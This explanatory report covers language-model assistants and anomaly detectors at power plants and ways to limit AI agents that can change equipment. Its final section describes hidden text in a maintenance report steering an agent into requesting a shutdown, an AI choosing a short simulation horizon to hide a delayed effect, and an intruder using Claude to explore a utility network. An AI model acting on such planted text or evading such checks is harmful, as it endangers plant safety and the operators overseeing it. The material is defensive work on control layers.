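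A model that fits in memory can still run slowly, because the processor has to read the parameters involved to produce each token. If the memory delivers 270 GB per second, reading 35 GB takes 0.13 seconds, which limits the model to about eight tokens per second. Some models therefore use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with 35 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token still takes up 35 GB, but the same hardware could in theory produce about 90 tokens per second.

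### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas plants

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, November 2026) describes a system that staff at two gas power plants use to investigate alarms and trips (automatic protective shutdowns). Fu and Gabriel both work for GE Vernova, which makes the plants' controllers.

A gas turbine's controller runs a large network of function blocks every few tens of milliseconds. Each block performs a small operation, such as comparing two values or starting a timer, and signals carry the results from block to block. When one of the protection signals becomes true, the controller trips the turbine. To find out why, an engineer works backwards from that signal through the block diagrams, which can take hours. No two plants have identical logic, so even a language model that knows turbines well in general can't explain the trip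 without the plant's own diagrams.

The team began with the document that engineers usually exchange, a 6,979-page PDF printout of one controller's logic. They converted the pages to images, gave them to a vision model (a language model that also accepts images) and told it to list every block, signal, connection and equation. The results for individual pages looked plausible, so they processed the whole document. They used Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the formula above, its weights take up 397 GB at 8 bits each, so it needed four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. The run took 3.1 hours and cost an estimated $124.

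Connection precision was 0.51, so only about half of the connections in the output matched real ones. If the errors are independent, a trace of three connections is entirely correct only 13% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). The model also got just 36% of the equations exactly right, compared with 75% in a 100-page sample. It left out a "not" in some equations, which reverses the condition.

Fu and Gabriel found three reasons why the printout was a poor source. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, but the model extracted blocks and signals from them anyway. Printed labels didn't always match the controller's internal names. Many connections continued on another page, but the model received one page at a time. The team couldn't measure how many real connections the model had missed, so the full error may be larger.

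The team then asked the controls engineers where the printout came from, and learned that the engineering software could export the same logic as a table. For the turbine controller, this table has 168,220 rows, one for each input or output of a block. Ordinary software on a laptop converts it in less than ten seconds into a graph, with blocks and signals as nodes and the connections between them as links. A graph of all seven controllers at one site has 221,406 nodes and takes less than 30 seconds to build. The team could have avoided the experiment by asking earlier, and they recommend that others look for an original data source before choosing a model.

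### Eight fixed operations instead of an agent

In the second prototype, the language model worked as an agent and planned its own search of this graph. It had tools to look up blocks, follow signals and write database queries, and it chose which to use at each step and when to stop.

The interface, however, had to support only eight kinds of request, such as showing what feeds into a signal or finding the path between two points, so the team wrote a fixed program for each. In the version now at the plants, simple rules sort each question into one of the eight types, with the language model as a fallback. Ordinary software fetches the evidence, and the language model explains it. The user also sees the evidence as a diagram, which the language model can't alter.

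Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, running each question three times. Both designs used the same graph and the same model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B at 8 bits, on an Nvidia GB10 computer with 128 GB of memory. This setup is close to the memory example above.

| Measure | Free-planning agent | Eight fixed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median time to answer | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
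| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database requests per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap of evidence between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The correctness scores are the weakest part of the comparison. A language model assigned them using reference answers that were also generated by software, and no engineer checked them independently. All 40 questions came from templates for the eight operations and concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, so the test gives little evidence about questions the fixed programs don't cover. The deployed system declines to answer those questions.

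The other measurements don't depend on the judge, and they matter more for a plant with one server. The agent took longer than 108 seconds on one answer in twenty, and colleagues who needed the same server might have had to wait. It made between 0 and 31 requests to the graph per question, so it occasionally answered without looking anything up. With the fixed operations, the same question always retrieved the same evidence. A reviewer can therefore repeat a query weeks later and see the evidence the engineer saw, if the plant has kept that version of the graph.

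One block name, RUNG_1, occurs in more than 150 places in the turbine controller, so when a name is ambiguous, the system lists the candidates and the user picks one. A trace covers at most 10 steps and 150 nodes, and the result records whether the trace hit either limit. After each change to the control program, staff export the logic again and rebuild the graph.

### A valve trip replayed

The assistant is an advisory system. Its server has read-only connections to the plant's alarm server and historian and can't write to the control system.

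To show how the system works in practice, Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025. The compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of the compressor, had not followed its command. Starting from the protection signal, the software traced the logic back through three blocks to an equation with four inputs:

(A or D) and not B and C

Here A indicates a difference between the valve's commanded and measured positions, and D keeps that fault active once it has occurred. The graph showed which conditions could cause a trip, and a separate function checked the historian to find which of them had occurred that day. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

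The language model's explanation of this trace seems to misdescribe C, a signal named L14HT, as a high-temperature condition. GE's signal names appear to follow the standard IEEE device numbers, in which 14 is an underspeed device, so L14HT is more likely to be a speed signal. An engineer who trusted the text might look for overheating. The diagram would still be correct, because the software copied it from the export without interpreting the name. Fu and Gabriel warn that the model's wording can contain errors.

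The team replayed one incident after the event, and the study covers one vendor's control format. It does not measure whether engineers now find causes faster or whether the plants run more reliably, partly because the sites' rules prevent the system from sending usage data to a central service. The two plants show that a language model can be useful under these constraints, but how much time it saves is still unknown.

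In this study, "air-gapped" means that site policy keeps plant data from leaving, so the model, the graph and the application all run on one local server. That server is connected to other machines inside the plant. Fu and Gabriel don't describe the equipment at the boundary, so the sites may be at C3, with controlled transfers, or at C4, with no outside connection.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon

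Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant, uses a language model for paperwork. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced the system, Neutron Enterprise from the start-up Atomic Canyon, in November 2024. It was said to be the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024).

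PG&E bought eight Nvidia H100 processors to run Atomic Canyon's software, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). At the usual 80 GB each, they have 640 GB of memory, five times as much as the computer in GE Vernova's comparison. Atomic Canyon first downloaded about 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then trained its models on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to handle nuclear terms and abbreviations.

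PG&E introduced the system in stages. The first users could search only public regulatory documents, so a setup mistake could not have exposed anything confidential. The company planned to add internal procedures and reports later, along with summaries and text recognition for scanned pages. A PG&E representative told KCBX that regular use began in August 2025 (*PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee*, 2026).

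PG&E estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, equivalent to seven or eight full-time jobs. That estimate doesn't show how many hours the software saves. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, considers the risk low because workers can go back to their old search methods if the software finds nothing. That fallback helps less if the software finds three relevant procedures and misses a fourth, because the worker has no reason to keep looking. The software can also summarize a document incorrectly, but the worker can still read the original.

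The system runs without cloud access so that internal documents stay on site. A server without cloud access can still be on a company's office network, so the system is not necessarily air-gapped. This may be enough for document search. The software needs no reactor measurements and no connection to the reactor's controls, so PG&E can protect the plant by keeping the software separate from it.

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body that inspects the plant and makes recommendations, first heard about the project from the news. After its representative made two fact-finding visits, the committee had no safety concerns. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the committee, saw a demonstration on another visit in December 2025. He reported that people still made the decisions and checked the results, but recommended that the committee review PG&E's plans for AI frequently.

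His caution seems justified, because the limits on the system's use are a company decision that could change. Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". But executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. Tamara Kneese of the research organisation Data & Society doubts that a nuclear plant that adopted generative AI for one narrow task would stop there.

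### Offline editions of commercial models

An operator who wants a closed model has fewer choices. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a platform that runs in the customer's own data centre and comes in air-gapped and connected editions. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped edition in August 2025, when the connected edition was still in preview.

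The air-gapped edition of Google Distributed Cloud runs without any connection to Google's cloud, but setting it up requires a separate machine with internet access. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how customers should download the software on that machine and bring it in on a portable drive. They should bring the manuals too, since they won't be able to look them up online. Google first surveys the site's space, power, cooling and connectivity, then a hardware supplier delivers complete racks.

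Once the software is inside, staff verify it with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. If the file changes, so does the code. Google's page mentions two types, SHA256 and MD5. Plants should use SHA256, because researchers showed in 2004 that two different files can have the same MD5 checksum. They should also get the correct checksum by a separate route, because an intruder who altered the software could also have altered a checksum stored on the same drive.

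New versions have to come in the same way, and help is harder to get. Google warns that its online support interface may be unavailable and refers customers to their account managers.

Google uses "air-gapped" to mean that the platform needs no connection to Google. The racks still have their own network, and the customer decides what else to connect to it. A utility could install the racks at its head office and let ten plants use them over private lines. Google could not reach the model, but each plant would depend on a connection that it might have to cut under an isolation plan.

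The connected edition is closer to a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes dedicated hardware that Google manages on the customer's local network. In its launch announcement, Google promised audit logs, access controls and updates that need no work from the customer. At its 2026 conference, Google Cloud offered the latest Gemini Flash models to connected customers as a preview. Before buying, an operator should find out whether it can postpone an update until the plant has tested it, and what happens if the connection is down for three months.

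### The capability an isolated plant gives up

Most plants that run their own language model will probably use an open-weight one, and the best of these trail the best closed models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

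The gap is wider inside a plant, because the best open models are too large for the plant's server. The table below shows Epoch AI's scores for four models from the first half of 2026 and the memory their weights would need at 8 bits. The two Qwen scores are for versions that Alibaba hosts, so a plant's own copy may do slightly worse.

| Model | Score | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 159.4 | Not available to download |
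| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 151.6 | About 1,000 GB |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters (open) | 146.1 | 397 GB |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters (open) | 144.9 | 35 GB |

The smallest model scores 6.7 points below Kimi K2.6 and 14.5 below GPT-5.5 Pro, so the limited size of the server nearly doubles the gap with GPT-5.5 Pro. However, the scores are uncertain by several points, and the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and the smallest model overlap. A larger server may not help much. The eight processors at Diablo Canyon could hold the larger Qwen model, but it scores only 1.2 points higher than the smaller one.

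The gap is easier to judge as a delay. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025, scored 147.3, higher than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released ten months later. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, a plant running the small Qwen model was therefore at least a year behind. This roughly fits Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

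The practical gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests that developers can't prepare for. It adds that these tests may instead exaggerate the gap, because outside companies often host the open models and may run them badly. A plant with poorly configured inference software would have the same problem.

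The delay also varies by skill. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. In a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about 7 months behind. A plant also doesn't replace its model every time a better one appears. A plant that installs a model that is a year behind and keeps it for two years will end up three years behind.

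General scores are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job in a plant. Fu and Gabriel also tried Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 pages of the control printout. Epoch AI rates it about ten points above the large Qwen model, but it got only 4% of the equations exactly right, while Qwen got 75%. Gemini may have had less detail to work with, because it received each page as about 1,700 tokens and Qwen received each as 8,800.

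GE Vernova's final design also relies less on the language model, because ordinary software does the tracing. A stronger model might write a better explanation, but it would get the same evidence. The gap between the older model and a stronger one probably matters more when engineers have not written a fixed operation for a problem, such as an unfamiliar combination of alarms during a storm. An isolated plant then has to rely on the older model or on its staff's experience.

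## Using AI to detect attacks and faults from inside the network

GE Vernova's assistant helps engineers after an alarm has gone off. To raise alarms, a plant can use monitoring AI, here called a detector, which can watch the machinery as well as the network. The main difficulty is that attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### From network traffic to an alarm

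The detector needs a copy of the network traffic. Many network switches can send a duplicate of every message to a spare port, and a tap, a small device installed in a cable, can copy the traffic on a single connection. Because the detector receives only copies, a turbine's controller still gets its messages if the detector crashes. But the detector can only check traffic that someone has set up to be copied. A tap at the plant's boundary will miss a command sent from an engineer's workstation to a controller if both are inside the plant.

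Software then decodes the industrial protocols. A Modbus message that changes a set point contains little more than a device number, a code for "write", a register number and a value. The detector needs the plant's own list of registers to work out that the register controls, say, a fuel valve. Mistakes at this stage make all later analysis unreliable. For example, several protocols share network port 102, and a language model can pick the wrong one, according to *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, a page by the OT monitoring vendor Insane Cyber.

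The next step is to combine the traffic with the sensor values, because an attack may show up in only one of them, as *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) points out. An intruder who copies alarm files from an unfamiliar laptop changes the traffic but not the exhaust temperature. A failing temperature sensor changes only the sensor values.

The detector learns what is normal from weeks or months of records. At our gas-fired plant, it might learn to predict exhaust temperature from fuel flow, load and outdoor temperature. One classical method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the few patterns in which measurements usually rise and fall together. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to compress and reconstruct the readings, and it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly.

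Both methods learn from whatever is in the records, including an intruder's activity. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) notes that some attackers get in before anyone installs a detector. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, suspicious activity began nine months before the attack, so a detector trained during those months might have learned to treat the intruders' activity as normal.

Once trained, the detector compares each measurement with its prediction:

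score = |measured value − predicted value| ÷ typical error

alarm if score > threshold

Suppose a model predicts an exhaust temperature of 600 °C, the sensor shows 612 °C, and the prediction is typically off by 3 °C. Dividing the 12 °C gap by the typical error gives a score of 4, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 3.5. The same gap would give a score of only 1 if the typical error were 12 °C.

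With many signals, the detector also has to allow for the fact that their errors tend to move together. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use a standard formula for this:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of gaps between measurement and prediction at one moment, and μ is the average of r in normal operation. Σ is a table of how much each gap usually varies and how closely each pair varies together. The score is higher for combinations of gaps that are less common in normal operation.

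Engineers set the threshold using the detector's scores on normal data that it hasn't trained on. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, uses the 99th percentile, so that 1% of normal scores exceed the threshold. To reduce that to 0.1%, an engineer with 100,000 normal scores would set the threshold just below the 100th highest. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

### How many alarms are false

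A detector that makes one judgement per second makes 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags one normal second in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the result is:

86,400 × 0.001 = 86 false alarms a day

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

real share = (detection rate × attack share) ÷ (detection rate × attack share + false-alarm rate × normal share)

Suppose intruders interfere with the plant for one hour a year, which is 0.0114% of the time, and the detector flags 90% of the seconds in that hour.

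(0.9 × 0.000114) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000114 + 0.001 × 0.999886) = 0.093

About 9% of the year's alarms are real, and they all come from the same hour.

Software can make false alarms more manageable by grouping consecutive ones. If a typical false alarm lasts ten seconds, staff get about nine groups a day instead of 86 separate alarms. But an attack would also appear as a single group, among more than 3,000 false ones a year. A detector could also check for attacks less often. If it checks every 30 seconds, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, but an attack may go unnoticed for half a minute longer.

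Far more of the alarms are useful if the detector also finds faults. If the plant has 50 hours a year of faults that staff would want to know about, such as sticking valves, and the detector flags them as well as it flags attacks, the share of useful alarms rises from 9% to 84%. That may justify the cost of the detector. However, staff may come to assume that every alarm is a fault and so mistake an attack for one. Workers at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the attack on a contractor's mistake.

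### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium loop

Researchers have tested few detectors on data from a real facility at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) reports such a test at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 53 signals, and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 signals.

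Each detector trained on undisturbed records of the process it would monitor. Blakely then altered the records to imitate an attack, such as by making a sensor drift slowly or replaying old readings. He used the same nine types of disturbance for both processes, although two needed equipment that the simulated plant lacks. In the main results, the altered values could be far from normal but stayed within each signal's permitted range, so an ordinary limit alarm caught none of them. Readings came every 30 seconds, and every detector had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

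The table shows the percentage of altered readings that the best classical and the best neural detector flagged.

| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Sodium loop, classical | Sodium loop, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100 | 34 | 6 | 1 |
| Small, plausible set-point changes | 100 | 1 | 100 | 12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
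| Related signals moved together | 100 | 41 | 100 | 2 |
| Sensors made noisier over time | 100 | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| Old readings replayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The neural detectors did much worse on the real loop, while simpler statistical methods still caught most disturbances. The comparison slightly favours the statistical methods, because it included four of them and only two neural detectors. Even a detector that flags only 10% of the readings in a long attack might be enough to alert someone.

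None of the detectors in the table caught the replayed readings, the method Stuxnet used. A plant is more likely to notice a replay if it also has a sensor whose signal bypasses the compromised controller.

Different detectors also miss different problems. One classical detector, which looks for sudden changes, did no better than guessing when a signal shifted by a constant amount. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. PCA caught the frozen sensors perfectly. A plant therefore benefits more from two detectors that measure different things than from two similar ones.

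Blakely can't tell whether the neural detectors did worse because the loop was real or because it was a different process. He created the disturbances by altering recorded data, so the controllers never reacted to them, and no attacker adapted to the detectors. He also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, which may understate the false alarms. The most important limit is that 96% of the segments in the loop's record showed steady operation, and none contained a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often change operating state, so the ranking may not hold for a gas-fired plant that starts every morning and stops every night.

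### Why results on SWaT may not carry over

Much of the other evidence comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute in six stages. Its best-known dataset, from 2015, covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days in which researchers attacked the plant, 41 times by one count.

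SWaT is valuable because its pumps and tanks are real, but attacks are far more common in its data than at a working plant. About 12% of the readings in the test period come from attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025). If the detector from the Bayes example had the same detection and false-alarm rates on SWaT, the higher frequency of attacks alone would raise the share of its alarms that are real from 9% at the plant to 99%.

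Some studies also use very few cases. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ways to stop a SWaT tank from overflowing and checked each proposal with a forecasting model. Their system prevented five of 15 simulated breaches. Two simpler forecasting models prevented four and two, so the system beat the better one by a single trial. The team used a formula to calculate the effect of draining the tank and did not test it on the real plant.

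Point adjustment, a common scoring method, makes results look better than they are because a detector that flags any moment of an attack gets credit for the whole attack. Suppose that attacks take up 12% of the recorded time, that each lasts 1,000 seconds, and that a program ignores the plant's data and flags 1% of all seconds at random. It will almost certainly hit every attack, so its adjusted detection rate is 100%. About 93% of the flagged seconds then count as correct, and the F1 score, which combines these two figures, is 0.96 out of 1.

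Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. In a test on a system that balances power supply and demand, *SRLR* reports an F1 score for the detector NSIBF of 0.75 without point adjustment and 0.99 with it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) proposes a way to test whether random guesses can still score highly under newer scoring methods. A buyer should ask a vendor for the number of false alarms per day and the number of separate attacks the product detected, since neither depends on point adjustment.

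A detector that works at one site may also fail at another. Blakely cites a comparison by Hartung and colleagues in which thirty methods' scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulation. However, *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports scores of 0.88 and 0.89 for a detector adapted from SWaT to two other testbeds, WADI and HAI. These are also research facilities with staged attacks, so the result shows only that a detector can transfer between testbeds.

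Even at a single site, normal operation changes over time. Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of normal readings. On SWaT, four of the five flagged around 80% of normal readings. At one judgement per second, that would be about 69,000 false alarms a day instead of 864. The fifth, GeCo, which derives rules from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

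The obvious remedy, repeatedly updating the detector's baseline of normal behavior, can train it to accept an attack. One SWaT attack lasted ten hours, and the researchers based each update on roughly the previous 12 hours, so some detectors came to treat the attack as normal. The researchers measured how well each detector ranked moments under attack above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.75 without updates, 0.76 when every detector was updated, and 0.81 when only those that had clearly drifted were updated. However, the researchers decided which had drifted after looking at each complete recording, which a plant can't do while an attack is under way.

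### What CIP-015-1 requires

A new standard will soon require US grid companies to monitor their internal networks, though not necessarily with AI. Earlier NERC rules concentrated on the perimeter, and anyone already inside was largely trusted. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order that approved the standard, calls this a gap, because a vendor or employee with authorised access can also be a risk.

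NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires owners to collect data on network activity, detect anomalies in it and evaluate them. Owners must keep the data on anomalies at least until they have finished dealing with them, and protect it from unauthorised deletion or changes. They can choose the detection method, so an alarm for any connection not on a permitted list might be enough. The standard doesn't require owners to compare the traffic with physical measurements.

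The data retention rule doesn't require owners to keep records of traffic that seemed normal. If a detector misses an intruder for six months, the rule may have allowed the owner to delete the evidence before investigators look for it.

The standard covers high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems that someone outside the perimeter can reach over a two-way network connection. A medium-impact plant whose only link is an outward data diode therefore appears to fall outside it. Malware on a USB drive could still spread inside such a plant with no required monitoring, though the exclusion makes sense for threats that arrive through the network. Systems under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rule are also exempt.

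Control centres have to comply with CIP-015-1 from 1 October 2028, and other medium-impact sites have about two more years, according to Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that the commission approved the successor standard on 10 August 2026 and that it will replace CIP-015-1 on 1 October 2029. The new standard also covers firewalls, login gateways, door-access systems and shared virtual-machine hardware, in phases that run until October 2031.

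Dragos, which sells monitoring products, found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the OT environments it assessed. These were presumably its own clients rather than a random sample, but many companies probably have a lot to do before 2028. In Dragos' *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, Wes Futrell, who supervises substation technical operations at Dominion Energy, advises companies to treat monitoring as a project and not just to "buy a box and stick it in the station".

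### Detection during an isolation period

A detector that learns on site looks for departures from the plant's normal behaviour. Other products compare traffic with threat intelligence, which is a list of the tools, internet addresses and methods used in known attacks. A vendor compiles this list from many customers and updates it through the cloud. Many plants will want both kinds of detection, because each finds attacks that the other misses.

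| | Detector that learns on site | Product that depends on a vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Finds best | Unusual behaviour, including unknown attacks and faults | Attacks that the vendor has seen elsewhere |
| After the connection is cut | Keeps working | Uses its last downloaded list, or stops if the analysis runs in the cloud |
| Misses during isolation | Attacks that resemble normal operation | Attacks that the vendor learns about after the cut |

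If a plant isolates itself for 90 days, its threat intelligence may be 90 days old by the end unless someone carries in updates. This is a particular problem in a conflict, when attackers are likely to use new tools.

Isolation can cause false alarms in a detector that learns on site, because it changes what is normal. The data historian stops sending data to the office, staff log in with local accounts, and engineers may restore machines from backups. A detector that has seen only connected operation could flag all of this, just when the plant has the least outside help to check alarms. Operators can prepare by recording traffic during isolation exercises and training a second version of the detector on it. Isolation also makes some attacks easier to spot. If a computer in a disconnected network keeps trying to reach an internet address, a simple rule can raise an alarm without any learning.

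Some vendors now sell equipment for sites with no outside connection. Insane Cyber offers a portable kit that it says provides its full monitoring capability without cloud or internet access. The company also describes an investigation at an industrial site in which a frontier AI model produced a first assessment in about ten minutes, where the company's best analyst would have needed roughly 120 hours. This is a single case, the 120 hours is an estimate, and the company gives no accuracy figure. A buyer should ask which parts of the AI analysis work offline, because frontier models usually run in their provider's cloud.

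Insane Cyber acknowledges that such a model, given data from a mine's powerhouse, may misidentify the site as an electrical substation and base every later conclusion on that mistake. The company therefore labels each finding as observed, inferred or assumed, and requires a person to review anything that affects safety. An isolated plant needs someone on site who can do that review.

### Whether visibility should come before AI

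In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Dragos chief executive Robert Lee (2026) argues that operators should be able to see what happens in their control networks before they add AI to them. He says many companies can't find the cause of an incident even now, because they never collected the data. AI that makes its own decisions would give investigators one more possible cause to examine. Lee also wants companies to be able to operate without AI, in case a vendor fails or withdraws its product.

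Lee reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The data comes from his own company, which sells this kind of monitoring. Organisations that monitor well probably also have larger security teams and better backups, so monitoring may account for only part of the difference.

Others believe that defenders need AI now. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says that only 12 examples of a certain control system may exist in the world, too few for anyone to develop a security product for it. AI agents could make protection tailored to such systems affordable, but attackers gain the same advantage. Alspach also reports a Dragos finding that an intruder at a water utility serving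 Monterrey, Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude in January 2026 to explore the network and identify an industrial gateway.

Insane Cyber's experience suggests that AI can provide some of the visibility Lee asks for. Some of its customers have thousands of devices at scattered sites but a security team of two or three people. At one mine, a model found systems that the operators didn't know they had.

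This is a good argument for using AI to analyse traffic, but the plant has to collect that traffic first. No model can find an unknown device on a part of the network whose traffic nobody copies. Lee is therefore right to put installing taps, listing the devices and keeping the records first. After that, a small team has little reason to delay using AI to read the data, provided the AI can't send commands. Lee's warning applies much more strongly to AI that controls equipment, because without those records nobody could reconstruct what it did.

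## Enforcing limits on an AI system at the site

An AI system that can change a plant's equipment needs limits that hold even when its model is wrong or someone has manipulated it. Nobody outside an isolated site can step in quickly, so equipment inside the site has to check and apply these limits (local enforcement).

### Six ways to restrict an AI system

Engineers can restrict an AI system on site in six main ways. The first five are listed roughly from least to most dependent on the model. The sixth, the safety system, depends on the model least of all but is listed last because it acts last.

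The most reliable restriction is to give the AI no write access, which a one-way link can guarantee in hardware. A read-only account is weaker, because an administrator can change it in a minute. Either way, the plant gives up the benefits of automatic control.

An AI that can write to the control system can be limited to a fixed list of operations. Engineers write and test a program for each operation, and the model only chooses one and fills in a few values, much as GE Vernova's assistant does for reading data. If the only operation on the list is "change the pressure setpoint of pump 3", the model can't load a new control program, whatever it requests.

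The list should also depend on the plant's condition. In a simulated mixing plant with a degraded pump, the small language model GPT-4o-mini switched on all the required equipment, but also the main pump, which the recovery plan excluded. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, counted 71 such errors among 184 activations, and a list that checked only whether the pump existed would have allowed all 71.

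A policy engine, a separate program between the agent and the plant's systems, can apply more detailed conditions. It compares each request with written rules, then forwards or refuses it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a design that checks requests against the real state of the system, so its guarantees depend on the checking software rather than the model. Rules can also cover the order of actions, as in the Agent-C system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). At a plant, such a rule might let an agent start a pump only after the outlet valve has opened.

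A policy engine limits what a deceived agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares it to an operating system, which can't stop a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but does limit what the program can do. If hidden text in a maintenance report leads an agent to request a shutdown, the engine can block the request. However, the hidden text may still influence the agent's next request, which the rules might allow.

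Range and rate limits in the controller apply to every command, including any that bypass the policy engine. Human approval depends more on the model, because the operator often judges a request by the model's explanation of it. The independent safety system can always shut the process down without the model or the operator. But it acts only when the process is already close to danger, and a shutdown is itself disruptive.

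### One request to raise a pump's pressure

Suppose an agent at an oil pipeline's pumping station calculates that the line could deliver more oil and asks to raise a pump's pressure setpoint from 60 to 64 bar. The agent is allowed to choose setpoints from 50 to 68 bar, the controller changes the setpoint by at most 1 bar per minute, and the safety system stops the pump at 75 bar.

The policy engine first checks the agent's identity, using a digital signature unique to that agent. It then checks whether the agent has permission to change this setpoint at this moment. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, distinguishes three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing limited actions for a person to approve, and acting alone within set limits. Our agent has the second level. The plant can lower the level, for example when a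 sensor fails, but the agent can't raise it by claiming that the situation requires more.

The requested pressure of 64 bar is within the allowed range. A daily limit of 5 bar on the total change stops the agent from raising the pressure to 68 bar in small steps that each look harmless.

Next, a simulation predicts the effect of the new setpoint. A downstream valve is due to close partway in 20 minutes, which will briefly raise the pressure. The predicted peak is 71 bar, above the plant's limit of 70, so the software refuses the request and gives the reason. The agent then requests a setpoint of 62 bar, which has a predicted peak of 69, and this request passes.

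A range check alone would have accepted 64 bar. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a reactor temperature that is a valid number but can't be reached because the cooling is already at its maximum. Simulation finds such problems, but it takes longer and must cover a long enough period. A simulation of only the next ten minutes would miss the valve problem. In ADMITBench, the plant's settings fix this period, so the AI can't shorten it to hide a delayed effect.

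The operator now sees the requested value, the predicted peak and the planned valve movement, all taken from the plant's systems rather than the agent's description. She may also know something that no database records, such as that a crew is working near the pipe. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends approvals that are narrow and limited in time. Her approval covers only 62 bar, and it expires after five minutes because the plant may have changed by then.

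A separate program, which holds the only password for writing this setpoint, sends 62 bar to the controller and reads the value back. It logs both requests, the refusal, the prediction, the operator's name and the result. For the next half hour, it compares the measured pressure with the simulated pressure. If they differ by more than 1 bar for a minute, it restores the old setpoint and suspends the agent's write access.

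| Step | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A request from an unknown program | A request from the right agent after someone has manipulated it |
| Permission | A command to another pump or valve | A harmful value for the permitted setpoint |
| Range and rate | 90 bar, or a sudden jump | A value that is normally safe but not today |
| Predicted effect | The pressure rise when the valve closes | Anything the simulation leaves out |
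| Approval | A conflict with work that only staff know about | An error the operator overlooks |
| Execution and read-back | A command that never reached the controller | A correct setpoint that the pump fails to follow |
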